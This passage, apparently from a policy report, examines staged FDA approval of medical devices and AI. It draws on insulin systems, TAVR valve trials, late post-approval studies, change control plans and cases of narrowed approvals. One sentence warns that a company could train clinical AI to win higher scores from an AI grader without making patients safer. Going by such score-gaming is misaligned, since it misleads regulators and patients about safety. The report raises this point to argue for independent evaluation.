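From about 2015, some people with diabetes built their own systems without waiting for approval, by connecting commercial pumps and sensors to free software. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised combinations after a patient received repeated insulin overdoses. But in a New Zealand trial of 97 people, Burnside and colleagues (2022) found that those randomly assigned to an open-source system spent about three hours more per day in the target glucose range than those using a pump and sensor without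 automation. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on one of the home-built systems, partly on data from people who had been using the original. Unapproved use therefore helped expand what the FDA allowed, because researchers had recorded the results.

Not everyone liked the product, despite the wider permission. In the first 670G trial, 80% of participants chose to keep the system. But when Lal and colleagues (2019) followed 84 patients at Stanford, about a third of those who had started the automatic mode stopped using it within a year, often because of sensor problems.

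### Heart valves: from the sickest patients to the healthiest

In aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart becomes stiff and narrow. Some patients are too frail to survive open-heart surgery to replace it. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), a doctor instead threads a folded valve up from the groin and expands it inside the old one.

Edwards Lifesciences widened the approval of its SAPIEN valves through a series of randomised trials called PARTNER and then another trial, EARLY TAVR.

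| FDA approval | Patients added | Trial size | Outcome counted | TAVR | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Too ill for surgery | 358 | Death within a year | 30.7% | 50.7% (no new valve) |
| October 2012 | High surgical risk | 699 | Death within a year | 24.2% | 26.8% (surgery) |
| August 2016 | Intermediate risk | 2,032 | Death or disabling stroke within two years | 19.3% | 21.1% (surgery) |
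| August 2019 | Low risk | 1,000 | Death, stroke or return to hospital within a year | 8.5% | 15.1% (surgery) |
| April 2025 | Severe disease without symptoms | 901 | Death, stroke or unplanned heart-related admission (median follow-up 3.8 years) | 26.8% | 45.3% (monitoring) |

The first trial shows why it made sense to start with the sickest patients. TAVR prevented one death in the first year for every five people treated. It also increased the risk of major stroke, which occurred within 30 days in 5.0% of patients who had TAVR and 1.1% of those who did not. Patients could reasonably accept that risk if they had no other good treatment, but not if they were likely to do well after surgery.

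Sicker patients had borne the risks of the early valves. By the time researchers tested TAVR in low-risk patients, the valves were better and doctors had more practice. Only 0.6% of TAVR patients in that trial had a stroke within 30 days, against 2.4% after surgery. Some of the improvement came from treating healthier people, but TAVR now compared favourably with surgery.

Moving towards healthier patients made the valve's durability more important, because a person of 65 may need it for twenty years, while a person of 85 may die before it wears out. Five years into the low-risk trial, 10.0% of TAVR patients had died, compared with 8.2% of surgical patients. The difference could be due to chance, but one-year results could not have shown how the two treatments compare over the long term. The FDA required Edwards to follow the trial's patients for ten years. The latest step also calls for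 caution, because most of the difference in EARLY TAVR came from hospital admissions, and death rates were similar.

Medicare's 2012 payment policy for TAVR required hospitals to enter their patients in a national registry. It also set standards for experience and staffing and called for a team that included a heart surgeon and a cardiologist. Medicare paid for unapproved uses only within an approved clinical study. Most people who need the operation are over 65, so a hospital that refused to report its cases would have lost most of its TAVR income.

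Carroll, Mack and colleagues (2020) describe 276,316 patients whom US hospitals entered in the registry between 2011 and 2019. Deaths within 30 days fell from 7.2% to 2.5% over that period. As in the trials, healthier patients explain part of the fall.

The FDA also used registry data to widen the limit without a new randomised trial. Doctors had been placing SAPIEN 3 valves inside worn-out surgical valves, sometimes off-label. In June 2017 the FDA approved this use for patients at high risk from repeat surgery, based on registry records of roughly 600 people. The records showed far fewer deaths than surgeons would have expected from a second open-heart operation, and randomly assigning such patients to that operation would have been difficult.

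Manufacturers could use the same registry for their post-approval studies. In summer 2026, the FDA listed none of its required studies of catheter aortic valves as delayed. It did list a delay in Medtronic's study of the MiniMed 780G, a newer insulin system approved three years earlier. Medtronic has to enrol new patients for that study, whereas the valve makers can use records that hospitals already have to keep.

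### Why these products got further than SEDASYS

| | Insulin systems | Catheter heart valves | SEDASYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | Better glucose control with less work, every day | Longer life, or no open-heart surgery | Quicker recovery for patients; lost fees for some clinics |
| Evidence for widening | A small study for each new group, usually without controls | Mostly randomised trials | Two required studies, both terminated |
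| Payment | Many insurers already covered pumps | Medicare paid from 2012, with conditions | Clinics paid for each use |
| Data from routine use | Sensor readings from every user | National registry | Mainly one hospital's publications |
| Maker's position | Medtronic already sold pumps | Edwards already sold surgical valves | Johnson & Johnson had the money but few sales |

Company size doesn't explain why Edwards persisted and Johnson & Johnson stopped, because Johnson & Johnson was much larger. Edwards's first group of patients was already worth serving, and the company could expect each new group to bring in more income. Ethicon faced an expensive study with no assurance that more hospitals would buy the machine afterwards.

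Users' own interest probably mattered most. A patient with a good insulin system notices the benefit every night, and some patients wanted one enough to build it themselves. Cardiologists who learned TAVR could treat patients they had previously sent to surgeons or sent home. Much of the saving from SEDASYS, however, went to insurers. Utah's refill software is in between. It may spare a patient a wait of several days, but patients whose doctors renew prescriptions promptly gain very little.

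Two successes aren't enough to show which of these conditions are necessary, especially since both met nearly all of them. They do show that a limit can be widened in different directions. Both had a study of each new group or, where a trial was impractical, good records of patients who had already received the treatment.

### How often required studies finish

Regulators who approve a product for a few patients often rely on a later study to decide whether to approve it for more, but such studies have a poor record.

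*Assessing the safety and effectiveness of devices* (2014) covers 223 studies that the FDA ordered between 2005 and 2011. Half required no more than 350 patients. If nobody in a study of 350 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 117. When the company and the FDA had not agreed on a study plan by approval, they took a median of 180 more days to agree on one.

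The completed studies were often useful, and the FDA asked for a label change after 31 of them (53%). A label change can add a warning instead of allowing a new use, so the 53% is not the share of studies that led to wider permission.

Many studies produce results too late to guide early use. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* looked at required and voluntary studies of devices approved in 2010 and 2011. Only about a third of these studies had finished and reported results within eight to ten years.

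Newer figures are mixed:

- Kadakia and colleagues examined devices in an FDA programme for promising new treatments. The agency had required 46 studies, and 19 of them (41%) were delayed, according to Craven (2025), in *Study*.
- *Medical Devices Applying for Outpatient Medicare Supplemental Payments* reports that five of ten required studies had finished by September 2024, after a median of three years.
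- Among devices approved for children from 2016 to 2021, only one required study that enrolled children had finished, according to *High-risk Therapeutic Devices Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*.
- The FDA's 2026 list contains more than 330 studies. It marks 46 as delayed, or about one in seven, and nine as on hold.

The last figure looks better than the others partly because many studies on the list have just begun and haven't had time to fall behind. The list also leaves out completed studies, so it can't give a completion rate. It does show how long a delay can last. The FDA approved a miniature telescope for the eye in July 2010, and a study of it was still marked as delayed sixteen years later.

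A regulator planning a staged approval should therefore expect about an even chance, at best, of having the required results within three or four years. Problems may surface sooner. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 35% had a serious recall, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. Devices with a required study were recalled more often than those without one (40% against 23%), perhaps because the FDA asks for studies when it already has doubts.

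Companies have little reason to finish post-approval studies quickly, since a device usually has full permission before the study starts. An expert quoted in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* said the incentive to run proper trials after approval is "so low." Penalties have also been rare. As of 2014 the FDA had never sent a warning letter over a late study. It sent two in March 2019, to the breast implant makers Mentor and Sientra.

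Staged approval should give the company a stronger incentive to finish its study, because it gains customers only if it does. SEDASYS had this arrangement and its studies still failed, so the reward has to be worth more than the study costs. Regulators could add a deadline, after which the permission lapses unless the company has reported its results. The deadline would have to allow for slow enrolment, or it would remove good products along with those whose makers neglected the study.

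### Updating the software without a new review

AI companies usually want to change their software long before a multi-year study ends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after review. A significant change normally requires a new application.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get some changes approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025, covers all three main routes to market. A plan has three parts:

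1. A description of the changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing and testing each change, including the result it must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a change is in the plan and passes the plan's tests, the company can release it without asking again. If the change fails, or the company tests it differently, the company will probably need a new application. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA (2024) warned that releasing a change in breach of the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.

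FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for companies, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during an imaging procedure. Under its plan, the maker may speed up the software as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains the software, makes it 20% faster, confirms the accuracy and releases it. If the maker then wants to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

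Plans can also cover new sources of data, such as another brand of scanner, and better performance in a particular group of patients, provided the group is already within the indications. For example, the maker of LumineticsCore might plan to retrain its retinal software on data from more young adults, for whom it raised more false alarms. It could not normally use the plan to add children, because the software is approved only for patients aged 22 and over. The FDA believes it would struggle to judge most changes to the indications in advance, though it may accept a few, such as use with an additional device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same limits in the August 2025 version of the guidance.

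A company therefore generally can't use a plan to extend an approval to sicker patients, which is the main purpose of staged approval. It probably can't use one to make an assistive system autonomous either, because software that replaces a doctor's reading has a different intended use from software that supports it. It can still use a plan to keep its product competitive while it collects evidence for a separate application.

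The guidance offers some protection against label creep. It calls for testing each new version against both the original and the previous version, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must also compare its own device with the version the FDA reviewed, unless the agency has since cleared the updated one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its maker updated the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used in training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups.

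Few companies have taken up the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives 10.2% for 2025, though the two counts may have used different methods. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers called the low use a "missed opportunity". The FDA asks for a short list of specific changes, and some companies may not know in advance which ones they will want.

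Generative AI makes such a list harder to write, because one update can alter a chatbot's answers to thousands of questions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a 2026 FDA discussion paper that suggests rerunning benchmark tests on modified devices. Companies increasingly use a second AI to grade the answers, and the discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence is enough when that grader chooses the update. The article proposes that clinicians evaluate the change independently. Otherwise, a company could train its software to get higher scores from the grader, whether or not patients were any safer.

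### Narrowing the limit again

Staged approval is much safer if the regulator can narrow the limit as well as widen it. The FDA can ask for a recall, add restrictions, narrow the indications or withdraw an approval. A recall usually corrects or removes faulty units without changing which patients the device is approved for, so the high recall rate doesn't mean that regulators often narrow a limit.

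Regulators have, however, narrowed a device's approved use after allowing its sale. The Wingspan stent holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, and the FDA allowed its sale in 2005 for people at risk of another stroke. A randomised trial of 451 patients later found that 14.7% of those given the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those treated with drugs and advice on risk factors alone. In August 2012 the FDA restricted the stent to a much smaller group, mainly people who had had at least two strokes despite intensive drug treatment, the latest more than a week earlier.

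The FDA also required a study of the stent in this smaller group. Alexander and colleagues (2019) reported that four of 152 patients (2.6%) had a stroke, bled in the brain or died within three days. The shorter follow-up and more experienced doctors account for some of the improvement, and the study had no comparison group. Even so, the narrower limit seems to have kept the stent available to patients it could help while protecting others from harm.

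A tighter limit can also lead a company to stop selling a product. In April 2018 the FDA restricted sales of Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, to doctors who agreed to go through a checklist of risks with each patient. US sales had already fallen by about 70% after an earlier warning. Three months after the restriction, Bayer announced that it would stop selling the device in the United States, citing business reasons.

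For autonomous medical AI, the equivalent step is to put a clinician back in charge of every case. Utah's acne trial requires this after a serious adverse event, but no regulator appears to have publicly ordered it for a medical AI already operating autonomously. The nearest example comes from driverless cars. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, but Cruise could still test them with a safety driver at the wheel.

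A trigger based on a single event suits a small trial but not a large programme. Suppose one patient in 50,000 has a serious reaction to a cream even when the prescription is correct. Among 500 patients, the chance of at least one reaction is 1%. Among 100,000 patients it is 86%, so even a system that always prescribed correctly would probably lose its autonomy. As a programme grows, the regulator needs a trigger based on the rate of harm, and should keep the single-event rule for mistakes the system should never make, such as prescribing to someone who has just said she is pregnant.

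Radiologists also have to be available to take the work back. In the breast screening example, software released 60,000 of 100,000 scans without a radiologist reading them. If two radiologists had to read each of those scans at a minute apiece, they would need 2,000 extra hours a year. A national programme that screened two million women would need 40,000 hours, or about 25 full-time radiologists, possibly at a few days' notice. If the programme had cut those posts, officials would have to choose between delaying everyone's results and leaving doubtful software in use. They could preserve the ability to withdraw the software by having radiologists read all the released scans for a few weeks each year, which would also show how many cancers the software was missing.
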